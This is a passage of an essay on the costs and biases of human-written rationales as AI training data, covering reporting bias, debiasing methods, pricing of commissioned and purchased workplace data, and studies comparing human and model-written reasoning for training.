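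*The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is roughly that people should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Under that maxim, there's little reason to mention an object's colour if everyone knows it. To measure the effect, the researchers asked people for the typical colours of objects and compared the answers with how often texts mention those colours. On most measures, the texts matched people's answers less well for objects with one usual colour than for objects that come in several.

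A chess player is unlikely to write "I recaptured because otherwise I'd have been a queen down." Such reasons explain a large share of moves in ordinary games, but a model trained only on comments might attribute most moves to clever plans.

Despite reporting bias, people still write down some obvious things. Almost a third of the sentences on GameKnot describe the move, which any reader can see on the board. Players seem more willing to state obvious facts about the position than about their own thinking.

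Larger models can partly overcome the problem. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large models such as GPT-3 avoided some of the errors that earlier studies had found in small ones. But *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that models trained on images and captions do poorly at kinds of reasoning that the captions seldom contain. Longer captions didn't solve this, and captions written by language models had the same gaps, but telling annotators what to include helped.

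These results are compatible. A huge collection of text will include a few mentions of a banana's colour, and a large model can make good use of them, but it has no mentions to use when nobody wrote a reason down. People who learn about something only through language can have similar gaps. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research showing that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals fit the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

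### Which decisions get explained, and to whom?

Grice's maxim also implies that the same person will give different reasons to different listeners. A strong player might explain a move to beginners by a general principle, but give a teammate the variations they had calculated. Both explanations can be honest. A director recording a commentary for people who have bought the film has good reason not to mention that the studio insisted on a scene. A doctor writing a case report leaves out whatever other doctors would take for granted.

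A developer can't tell what an explanation omits without knowing its audience, so it would be sensible to record where each text came from and train the model with that information. The model could then learn that players write about principles for beginners, without inferring that players think about those principles during a game.

Publishers also affect which decisions a collection contains. Journals select case reports about instructive patients, so routine diagnoses hardly appear. Game studios usually write postmortems about games they have released. A studio that cancels a game has no product to promote, and if the studio has closed, there may be nobody left to write a postmortem.

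Postmortems can make a risky decision look safe when only studios that released a game publish them. Imagine that 100 studios replace their game's engine halfway through development. Seventy run out of money, 30 release a game, and 10 of those publish a postmortem. Another 100 studios keep their engine, 60 of them release a game, and 20 of those publish a postmortem. The 30 postmortems would include 10 from studios that changed engines, all of which released a game. A model trained on them would learn how those studios explained their choice, but not that changing engines halved a studio's chance of releasing a game.

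The surviving teams' reasons may also be unusual. Perhaps they changed engines because they had plenty of money, while most of the 70 did so out of desperation. In that case, even postmortems that were truthful and free of hindsight bias would give a false picture of why studios change engines.

### How good is forum commentary?

Anyone can annotate a game on GameKnot, so weak players' explanations appear alongside strong players'. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024), five experienced players rated five comments on each of 50 moves, one from GameKnot and four written by programs.

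One of the four was the model that Jhamtani and colleagues trained on GameKnot in 2018. The other three used GPT-4o, one by itself, one with a chess engine's evaluation of the move, and one with both the evaluation and a list of relevant concepts such as king safety. To make the list, Kim and colleagues trained classifiers to detect each concept in the internal calculations of Lc0, the engine that LLAMIA also used. They then picked the concepts whose scores changed most when the player moved.

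The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Who wrote the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Average words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GameKnot members | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| 2018 model trained on GameKnot | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with engine | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

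GameKnot members' comments were much more accurate than those GPT-4o wrote by itself, which often mentioned illegal moves or pieces that weren't on the board. The members' comments were about as correct as the best system's, but shorter and less complete. The 2018 model scored well on correctness mainly because its comments contained very little information, as in "Black moves his queen to a safe square."

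These results are from 2024, and models have since become far better at chess. QUEEN, for example, plays at about grandmaster level. GameKnot's comments would probably compare less well with those of a current system. The study is also small, and its raters agreed only moderately on correctness and much less on the other qualities.

Nobody asked the raters whether a comment gave the player's reason, so the ratings could be misleading on that point. In one example, Black moves a queen to attack. The GameKnot comment says that exchanging a rook will give more chances to attack the king. The comment from GPT-4o by itself praised the same move for avoiding exchanges, and the comment from the version with concepts was about supporting a pawn close to promotion. This last comment may be better advice, but only the GameKnot comment mentions the plan to exchange a rook.

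### Changing the collection or correcting the data

A developer commissioning data can prevent some of these biases. Geva and colleagues suggest testing the model on new writers while collection continues. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each annotator a different random sample. The developer can also hide the decision until the writer has listed the options, and ask explicitly for reasons that seem too obvious to mention.

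Choosing people with relevant experience helps too. Munir and colleagues describe a study of tweets from Chicago in which students noticed less aggression than members of the community did. Adding more students from the same background might not have closed this gap.

*HypoNLI* (2020) objects that changing how annotators work makes collection slower and more expensive. It instead tests two ways to correct for artifacts during training. Down-sampling discards some of the examples with patterns that give away the label. Adversarial debiasing trains the main model alongside a second model that predicts the label from the hypothesis alone, and penalises the main model whenever the second predicts correctly.

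Filtering can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear only in the other two groups and become a clue to those labels instead. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. A dog is an animal, so a model should learn that replacing "dog" with "animal" often makes a sentence vaguer but still true. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead of eliminating them.

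Reweighting keeps all the examples but reduces the influence of the easy ones. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) does this with a second model that sees only the hypothesis. In the usual form of the method, training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_hypothesis-only(label)

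Suppose the correct label is contradiction and the main model gives each label a probability of 1/3. By itself, it would have a loss of −log(1/3), or 1.10. If the hypothesis contains "nobody", the second model might give contradiction a probability of 0.84. The combined probability is also 0.84, so the loss is only 0.17 and the main model learns little from the example. If the second model also gives each label 1/3, the loss stays at 1.10. After training, the developer uses the main model alone.

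Removing this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points. That may understate the step's benefit, because SNLI's test set contains the same artifacts as its training data, and a model can score higher by using them.

These corrections suit labels better than rationales. To reweight rationales, a developer first needs something for the second model to predict, such as whether the move was good. The correction could also work against a developer who wants to model how players explain themselves. If players really do write "unfortunately" after their blunders, the model should learn to do so too. Filtering and reweighting also can't supply reasons that nobody wrote.

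### Which biases show up in the data?

Some biases leave patterns that a program can find, while others can only be measured by comparing the data with something else.

| Bias | Can the data alone reveal it? | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giveaway words and templates | Yes | Hide part of each example and see whether a model can still guess the answer |
| Writers' personal habits | Yes, if the data identify the writers | Test on people the model hasn't trained on |
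| Changes during a long session | Yes, if the data record the order | Compare early and late work, with the items in random order |
| Copying from instructions | Partly | Compare the texts with the instructions, then collect some without examples |
| Knowing the answer beforehand | Partly | Measure shared wording, then compare with writers who didn't know |
| Use of language models | Unreliably | Record keystrokes, with the writers' consent |
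| Writing to please the client | No | Vary the pay or the rules for rejecting work |
| Reporting bias | No | Ask people directly, or compare with a full record of events |
| Writing for an audience | No | Have the same person explain the decision to someone else |
| Missing failures in postmortems | No | Find a list of all projects, including cancelled ones |

Parmar and colleagues showed that workers copied the instructions. They could not show how far the workers' questions differed from those people would naturally ask, because they knew of no dataset of complex natural questions to compare them with.

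Annotated chess games are an exception for one kind of selection, because the file usually contains every move, including those the player didn't comment on. A developer can therefore check whether players tend not to comment on recaptures, moves in lost positions or, if the file includes clock times, moves made in a hurry.

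## What a usable rationale costs

A developer can reduce most of these biases by recruiting more writers, discarding more records or collecting the data again, but all of these cost money. The same formula gives the cost of a rationale from either source:

cost per usable rationale = (acquisition + cleaning + pairing + rights) / (records × yield)

The acquisition cost is what the developer pays a writer or seller for the records. Cleaning includes removing junk, duplicates and personal details. The rights cost covers permissions, legal advice and any settlement with people who object later. A record can be a chess comment, an email or one step of a dungeon run, as long as the yield is the usable share of those same records.

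Suppose a developer spends $5,000 on 25,000 chess annotations, or 20 cents each. If 20% are usable, the share Kim, Sheng and colleagues kept, each usable one costs $1. If only 1% are usable, each costs $20. Found data that is cheap per word can therefore be expensive per usable rationale, because the developer also pays for the text that explains nothing.

Filtering early helps. If the developer discards the unusable records before pairing, the cost per rationale becomes

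(a + c + r) / y + p

where a, c and r are the costs of acquiring, cleaning and clearing the rights to one record, y is the yield, and p is the cost of pairing one rationale. A low yield then multiplies the first three costs but not the fourth.

Commissioned data doesn't have a perfect yield either. Reviewers accepted only about 70% of the students' work for COIG-Writer on the first pass, and about a fifth of the Game of 24 recordings contained nothing relevant. But these yields are far higher than those of most found sources.

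### What MIRI offered

MIRI's dungeon runs have unusually clear prices. It offered $20,000 for each of the first 10 runs and then $1 million for 100 more.

| | First 10 runs | Next 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per run of 1,000 steps | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Price per step | $20 | $10 |
| Price per word | 6.7 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Price per word of thought, if the story is free | 8 cents | 4 cents |

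Pairing costs almost nothing in this format, so the price per step is close to the price per rationale.

One person complained that MIRI was offering less than writers get for fiction. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association at the time regarded 8 cents a word as the minimum professional rate for short stories. But MIRI was asking for a first draft of someone's thoughts, which should take less time than a polished story.

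How good the pay was depends on how fast people can write. Two months of full-time work is roughly 350 hours, so MIRI's estimate of two months per run implies about 860 words an hour and pay of $57 an hour. Someone who wrote 400 words an hour would earn about $27 an hour, or half that at the lower price, which also had to cover whoever recruited and managed the authors.

One volunteer thought the dungeon master's role sounded like fun and offered to do it for a dollar a step if somebody else organised the work. At MIRI's expected pace, that is about $3 an hour. A developer who finds people who enjoy the task may pay a small fraction of the professional rate, but one offer is too little evidence to budget for 100 runs at that price.

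MIRI paid only for work that met its standard, so the writers bore the cost of rejected work. This protects the buyer when little of the work is usable. MIRI paid $5,320 for the first partial run it accepted, which had 266 steps.

### What experts charge

Builders of expert systems had paid much more. In Project Halo, Paul Allen's company Vulcan had three teams translate about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into formal logic. Their programs then had to answer exam questions and justify the answers. According to the project's 2004 report, the translation cost about $10,000 a page. At 400 words a page, that is $25 a word, nearly 400 times what MIRI offered per word for its first runs.

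The textbook already existed, so most of that money paid for translating it. A language model can train on the English text directly, which removes Halo's largest cost. The time of people who know the subject is still expensive.

One expert solution to a hard problem can cost more than $1,000, according to a 2025 source cited by Mendes and colleagues, who developed the DAIL method for filling gaps in expert solutions. The prizes for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult academic questions, make this figure plausible. The organisers divided a $500,000 fund into $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, an average of $909 per prize. Contributors had to supply a rationale with every answer. Many others contributed without winning a prize, partly because the organisers offered to list them as co-authors.

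Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, said in late 2025 that it paid them an average of more than $85 an hour. At that rate, $1,000 buys less than 12 hours of work. An expert could easily spend that long inventing a problem nobody has published, solving it, writing up the solution and answering a reviewer's questions. Explaining a single chess move should take minutes, so the $1,000 figure is a poor guide to the price of ordinary rationales.

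For one of their two mathematics datasets, Mendes and colleagues used 669 Olympiad proofs from the website of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and let them use and release the proofs. Commissioning that many solutions at $1,000 each would have cost $669,000. Chen's solutions are exceptionally good found data because nearly every one is usable and already paired with its problem. A developer should look for someone like Chen before hiring anyone, although few fields have such a person.

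### The trade in old office messages

Since 2025, AI companies have been buying the internal records of businesses, often ones that are closing down. In an early example, the captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails, files and Jira tickets (which track tasks and faults) for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to a Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down, arranged the sale.

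Landymore reports in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that SimpleClosure had handled nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders. Forbes put the price at $10,000 to $100,000 per archive, according to index.vn. If the total was close to $1 million, the average was only a little over $10,000, so most archives must have sold near the bottom of that range, and the cielo24 sale was far from typical.

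Prices may have risen since. By October 2026, SimpleClosure had handled more than 150 deals through its sales platform and expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). That would average about $67,000 per deal for 150 deals, or less if the number of deals grows.

| Company | What the buyer got or wanted | Price |
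| --- | --- | --- |
| cielo24 | 13 years of messages, tickets, emails and files | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Keelan Miskell's crypto start-up | Code | About $25,000 |
| The same start-up | Workspace data from Google, Notion, Figma and Slack | Probably about $15,000, still unpaid in October |
| Warmly, a maker of AI agents | Messages, code records, files and meeting transcripts | Offer of up to $300,000, which Warmly refused |
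| Spirit Airlines | Emails, messages, files and code | $10 million |

Mercor made its offer to Warmly eight days after Warmly announced its sale to another company, as 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) reports. Warmly's refusal shows that completed sales record only the prices sellers were willing to accept. A company that still has customers to lose may want much more than a founder who can't pay the last bills. In Miskell's case, the code sold for more than the conversations about it, even though a developer would expect most of the reasons to be in the conversations.

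For Spirit, which stopped flying in May 2026, the price per message depends on which count is used. Early reports gave about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, or 1.7 cents each. A November court filing listed about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). That lowers the price to 0.4 cents, even if none of the total is assigned to the code and the 91 million files.

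If one item in 1,000 contained a usable rationale, the purchase price alone would be about $17 per rationale on the first count and $4 on the second. Duplicates may account for some of this difference, since a memo to 500 employees could appear in 500 inboxes, and a developer would want to train on it only once. The formula requires the number of distinct records, which none of these reports give.

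### How much reasoning do the archives contain?

Buyers want records of how people communicate and make decisions, according to TechSpot, but nobody seems to have published how many such records a workplace archive yields. Nick Heiner of the data company Surge AI told MIT Technology Review that one company's Slack messages can be more valuable than another company's entire Slack, email and calendars if the conversations are varied and in-depth. This suggests that yields differ enormously between companies. The magazine also noted that no company had released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives.

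Many buyers aren't looking for rationales, so we can't infer the cost of a usable one from market prices. Surge uses archives to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise tasks. A realistic inbox needs meeting invitations, small talk and out-of-date attachments, which are nearly worthless to a developer who wants to know why someone made a decision.

Many office decisions are also made in conversations that leave no written record. Two engineers may argue for a week in a chat channel, settle it over lunch and then write "going with option B". A model developer with the chat log would have the arguments and the choice, but not the deciding reason. In other cases, a manager gives the staff a different reason for a decision than the one given to the board.

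When the reasons do exist, they can be spread across several systems. In an example from 财联社, a support ticket records that an employee can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, someone emails the solution, and GitHub records the code change. Joined, these four records might explain the engineers' decision better than any chess comment explains a move. Otherwise, the reasons in the Slack discussion stay separate from the code change they explain.

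Finding and joining such records has become much cheaper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, coded the Game of 24 transcripts for about 1.5 cents each. But at that price per item, coding Spirit's archive would cost $9 million on the lower count, almost as much as Google paid for the data. A sensible developer would start with a cheaper method, such as a search for words like "because" and "instead", and run the better model only on the results. That search would miss people who give reasons without those words.

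These archives also come largely from companies that failed, which is the opposite selection bias from game studios' postmortems. Landymore asks whether a failed company's practices are the best preparation for an AI system meant to succeed in business. That is a concern for a developer who wants better decisions, but the failures are useful for predicting what people do, provided the collection also includes some companies that survived.

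### Uploading real work for pay

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was mixing found and commissioned data. It and the training-data firm Handshake AI asked contractors to upload work they had done in past or current jobs, as Outlook Business reports in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. The two companies wanted the file itself, such as a presentation, spreadsheet or code repository, and the request that had led to it. The contractors also had to describe the task.

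The file and the request are found data, since someone made them for an employer or client, but the description is commissioned. The person who did the work picks out the request and the result that belong together, which avoids much of the pairing work an office archive requires. This approach also avoids buying thousands of messages to get one useful example.

A request and a finished spreadsheet don't show why the contractor built the spreadsheet that way. The developer could ask for a page of reasons at the same time, including the options the contractor rejected. This would be a retrospective report, and the contractor could check old drafts and emails for evidence. If it took an hour at Mercor's average rate, it would add about $85 to the cost of each example. Nothing in the reports indicates that OpenAI asked for this.

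The main hidden difficulty is confidentiality. OpenAI told contractors to remove private and proprietary information before uploading anything, and gave them a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing". According to Storyboard18, lawyers warned that this relies on each contractor to recognise what is confidential. A contractor who built a pricing model for a client may remove the client's name but leave in the prices. The contractor may also have no right to share the file, however well they clean it.

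### Paying for the right to use it

Most commissioned writers sign a contract that settles what the developer may do with their text, but an office archive contains the words of hundreds of people who made no such agreement. Companies sell these archives for AI training, often without their workers' knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026). Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected in Forbes that the data concern "identifiable people".

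A buyer also needs to know that the seller has the right to sell the data. Company archives include messages from customers and suppliers, and sometimes documents received in confidence. SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train its Grok models. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a defunct company in Europe can't sell data it never had a right to. If the sale is invalid, the buyer may be unable to recover its money from a company that no longer exists.

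Removing personal details takes more than deleting names, because a phrase like "the only pilot who flew both routes in March" identifies someone just as well. SimpleClosure's chief executive told Forbes that parts of its platform were still in testing because the company wanted this process to be "rock solid". Bobby Samuels, who runs the data company Protege, warned that careless anonymisation could let buyers track individuals' activities, and that a model could repeat private details in its output.

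Cleaning can also destroy the links that make an archive worth buying. If a program replaces an engineer's name with "Person 12" on Slack and "Person 80" in the code records, nobody can tell that the engineer who argued for a change also made it. The Spirit contract therefore required the cleaning to preserve referential integrity, meaning that the same person or file should keep the same substitute label everywhere (Constantin, 2026, *Spirit Airlines data*). Consistent labels help with pairing records, but they also make re-identification easier, because one revealing message can expose everything else under that label.

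Google was to choose and pay the firm that cleaned the data. It accepted further conditions after the flight attendants' union sued and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). An independent assessor, whom the union helps to choose, must review the cleaned data. Google also agreed not to try to identify anyone and to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. The union withdrew its objection, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November, three months after the auction.

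These conditions raise the numerator of the formula and may also lower the yield. Safety records are where airline staff would be most likely to explain why they delayed a flight or overrode a procedure. There are excellent reasons to leave these records out, but doing so would deprive a developer interested in rationales of some of the best material in the archive.

Books are a different problem, because the author usually owns the text and may sue. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. For an 80,000-word book, that is just under 4 cents a word, slightly more than MIRI's lower price for new writing.

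Buying a book normally costs much less than settling over a pirated copy. A developer could buy a second-hand chess manual for a few dollars and scan it, and training on the text would be lawful under that ruling. Other courts may disagree, so some developers prefer a licence. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal to license their books for three years of AI training at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. That is about 6 cents a word, nearly MIRI's price for its first ten runs. A licensed chess manual might still be good value, since a large share of its sentences explain something.

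### An illustrative comparison

The following figures are illustrative. The $20,000 is MIRI's real price for one of its first runs, and the $50,000 is within the range Forbes reported for an archive. The other costs, the archive's size, and the yields are all assumptions.

| | Office archive | Dungeon run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquisition | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Cleaning | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Pairing | $20,000 | $0 |
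| Rights | $10,000 | $0 |
| Total | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| Records | 500,000 messages | 1,000 steps |
| Words | 10 million | 300,000 |
| Cost per word | 1 cent | 7 cents |
| Cost per rationale at the higher yield | $20 (1% usable) | $23 (90% usable) |
| Cost per rationale at the lower yield | $200 (0.1% usable) | $42 (50% usable) |

The archive costs a seventh as much per word as commissioned data in both cases. At the higher yields, a rationale costs about the same from either source, but at the lower yields, one from the archive costs almost five times as much. In practice, pairing would cost less when there are fewer rationales to pair, but even free pairing would only reduce the cost of a rationale from the archive at the lower yield to $160.

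The archive's yield is also much harder to guess. If 90% of the dungeon steps are usable, the archive is cheaper when more than about one message in 117 contains a usable rationale. A buyer could estimate the yield by reading 1,000 random messages before making an offer. The sample should contain about ten usable rationales if the yield is 1%, and about one if it is 0.1%. A buyer who went ahead only after finding at least four would confuse these two cases no more than about 2% of the time. The messages are short, so someone could read the sample in an afternoon if the seller and its former employees allowed it.

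## What models learn from each kind of data

A rationale is worth paying for only if a model learns something useful from it. Researchers have mostly tested this in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and training models on human reasoning has worked surprisingly badly there.

### Fifty problems, solved by people and by a model

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a few dozen worked solutions can turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it tries ideas, checks them and corrects mistakes. The researchers took 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, such as finding every whole-number solution of x² + 2y² = z².

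Volunteers who had once competed in mathematics, and were now students, professors and engineers, wrote solutions to all 50. The solutions then went through three revisions, each meant to teach the model more:

1. In the first version, the volunteers described their thinking in as much detail as they could. The researchers told them not to imitate reasoning models.
2. The second version divided each solution into phases, with headings such as "Let's consider a straightforward approach", "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach".
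3. The third added a section near the start that tries special cases or a much simpler problem, as a teacher might suggest.
4. The fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each version. They trained another copy on solutions to the same problems from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They had the reasoning model attempt each problem 512 times and kept one attempt that reached the right answer and was about as long as the human solutions. They also had an ordinary language model edit the fourth human version, using two sets of instructions.

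Each copy then attempted each of 256 recent competition problems 64 times. In the table, the single-attempt score is the average over all 64 attempts. The majority score counts a problem as solved if the most common of the 64 answers is right.

| Training text | Solutions | Average length in tokens | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
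| Human, second version | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, third version | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model from instructions | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Fourth version, edited from instructions and examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Written by an ordinary model | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Written by the reasoning model | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

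In a typical attempt, the copy trained on the first version of the 50 careful human solutions solved about 14 of the 256 problems, and the copy trained on QwQ's solutions solved about 49. The original model also solved about 14 (5.4%) with no extra training, when its prompt included 20 of QwQ's solutions. The copies trained on the three revisions of the human solutions all scored lower on single attempts than the copy trained on the first version.

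The majority scores are less discouraging. The first version trained on human solutions reached 15.2%, close to the 16.1% of a maths model more than twice its size. The larger model was much more consistent, scoring 11.7% on single attempts. The smaller one could find a fair number of right answers, but not reliably.

### Why did the human solutions teach so little?

Du and colleagues think one reason is that people write up a solution after they have found it. A model working through a geometry problem might derive that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are, and then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. Someone who has already solved the problem may first state that the triangle is equilateral and justify it afterwards. Their solution is a retrospective report that leaves out much of the search.

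The fourth version, which scored 4.5%, should have corrected this, but putting known steps into a plausible order doesn't recover the ideas a solver tried and then forgot. The volunteers wrote their solutions instead of thinking aloud, so the experiment didn't test concurrent reports. Someone could test them by recording people thinking aloud as they solve the same 50 problems, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with the Game of 24.

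The researchers also offer style as an explanation. Several people wrote the human solutions, each in their own way, while QwQ's all sound alike. Fifty examples may be too few for a model to learn what the different writers have in common. The improvement after editing fits this explanation, since editing made the solutions more uniform. But editing also changed other things, and one edited set was less than half as long as the original. Uniform writing can also explain very little, as the templates that workers used for e-SNLI did.

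Some more obvious explanations were wrong. When Du and colleagues deleted the ten most common stock phrases from QwQ's solutions, including "but wait", the score hardly changed, at 18.7%. The second human version used "but wait" as a heading and gained nothing from it. Fifty of QwQ's solutions with wrong answers produced a score of 21.2%, slightly better than 50 with right answers. It also made little difference whether the problems were easy or hard, or whether the 50 solutions covered 50 problems or ten. Scores rose somewhat with longer solutions, from 19.7% at an average of 2,400 tokens to 23.3% at 6,000.

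That leaves the overall structure of the reasoning, which Du and colleagues believe is the key, although they can't say which part of the structure matters. They still think carefully written human reasoning could work, and they have released all four versions for others to try. (Anyone who trains on them now is using found data.)

Models seem to pick up structure from their training data. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares two copies of a small model, one trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and the other on solutions by gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1 tends to propose many ideas, while gpt-oss-120b tends to settle on one and develop it. On new problems, the copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a 12% higher probability of following one proposal with another. If a developer has a language model add reasons to human decisions, a model trained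 on the result may therefore also learn the first model's reasoning patterns.

### Wrong answers from a model, right answers from people

Fifty examples is a very small dataset, but *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found much the same thing with thousands of examples. The researchers used MATH, a set of competition problems with 7,500 human solutions for training. A language model, Gemma-2-27B, attempted each problem 64 times. Where possible, the researchers saved one attempt that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. They trained smaller models on each kind of solution and tested them on 500 other problems.

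| Model trained | Human solutions | Gemma's solutions, wrong answers | Gemma's solutions, right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 53% | 52% |

The first three models learned more from Gemma's wrong answers than from people's correct ones, even with about 1,400 fewer wrong answers to train on. The smallest Gemma and Llama may have learned nothing from the human solutions. Those two models had already scored 17% and 19% without training, with four worked examples in the prompt.

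These are the best scores each model reached at any point in training, which overstates the performance of a model whose score fluctuates. Averaged over all of training, Llama scored 17% with human solutions and 15% with Gemma's wrong answers, so its higher best score with wrong answers may be due to chance. For the smallest Gemma, the kinds of data rank in the same order by average score as by best score.

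Qwen is a clear exception. It started at 53%, and no other training data the researchers tried, including solutions by larger Qwen models, beat the human solutions. Chandra and colleagues think Qwen was already so good at these problems that further training could add little. On a set of programming tasks, where it was weaker, Qwen scored 28% after training on human solutions and 45% after training on Gemma's failed programs.

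A solution with a wrong answer can still contain good reasoning. In one problem, a student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. There are nine possible combinations. In one attempt, Gemma correctly split the problem into three cases with three combinations each, but miscounted two of the cases as having six and got 15. A model could learn the right method from that attempt. In another, Gemma counted the same three combinations three times and reached nine by luck.

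Correctness mattered much more in Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. Models trained on solutions that reached the target scored 34% to 38%, about twice the score of models trained on failed attempts. There were no human-written solutions to these puzzles, so the result only compares correct model-written solutions with incorrect ones.

### How close is the text to what the model would write?

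Chandra and colleagues think human solutions do badly because they are unlike anything the model would write itself. One sign of this is the loss before training starts. For the smallest Gemma, it averaged 0.86 per token on the human solutions, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 on the larger Gemma's right and wrong ones. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, we can convert it back:

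e^(−0.86) ≈ 0.42 and e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.57

The small model typically gave each token a probability of about 42% in a human solution and 57% in one of Gemma's. More of the training on human text may therefore go into learning how people phrase things, which doesn't help with the mathematics. This would also fit Du and colleagues' results, because QwQ and the model they trained come from the same family.

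To test the idea, Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. One problem is to find the probability that a random point in a square with sides of 4 lies within one unit of the centre. The human solution equates this with the probability of landing inside the unit circle, "since this circle is by definition the set of points" at that distance. Gemma's paraphrase has the reader imagine a circle with a radius of 1. Both then divide the circle's area by the square's to get π/16.

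Training on the paraphrases raised the smallest Gemma's score from 17% to 20%. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma went from 30% to 37%, its best result with any data. Paraphrasing also helped all three models the researchers tested on programming.

Closeness is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers measured it with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and paraphrasing lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873. That is a fall of 0.03 in loss, while the gap in loss between human and model-written solutions was 0.29. If the two measurements are comparable, the paraphrases closed about a tenth of the gap in loss but half the gap in the smallest Gemma's score. Perhaps the paraphrases also helped because they were clearer or more alike.

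Training on text close to the model's own can also lower its performance. The researchers had Gemma write deliberately absurd solutions, such as one that calculates the lemons needed for a batch of lemonade by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. These had a starting loss of 0.59, about the same as Gemma's good solutions, but training on them alone cut the smallest model's score to 8%. The model scored 18% when absurd solutions made up a quarter of the data, still just above its score with the human solutions, and 14% when they made up half.

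The lesson for developers who want better performance is to keep the human content and let a model reword it. DAIL similarly has a model rewrite experts' solutions, although the model also fills in missing steps.

The lesson is different for a developer who wants to predict people. A paraphrase would turn "then... no, can't see it. Four minutes" into a tidy sentence and remove the hesitation. The high loss on human text also measures how badly the model predicts what people write, and this developer wants training to reduce it.

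### DeepSeek's case against human reasoning

DeepSeek used almost no human reasoning to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. People write slowly, so a method that depends on their reasoning is hard to scale up. Human reasoning also contains cognitive biases. Finally, a model that copies people may never discover better ways of reasoning that people don't use.

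DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. The rewards depended only on the answer and a simple format, not on the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had given it examples to copy at this stage.

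This is strong evidence that a model can learn to solve checkable problems without commissioned rationales, but weaker evidence that human rationales would have held the model back. The main results compare successive versions of DeepSeek-R1, none of which trained on reasoning that people had written from scratch.

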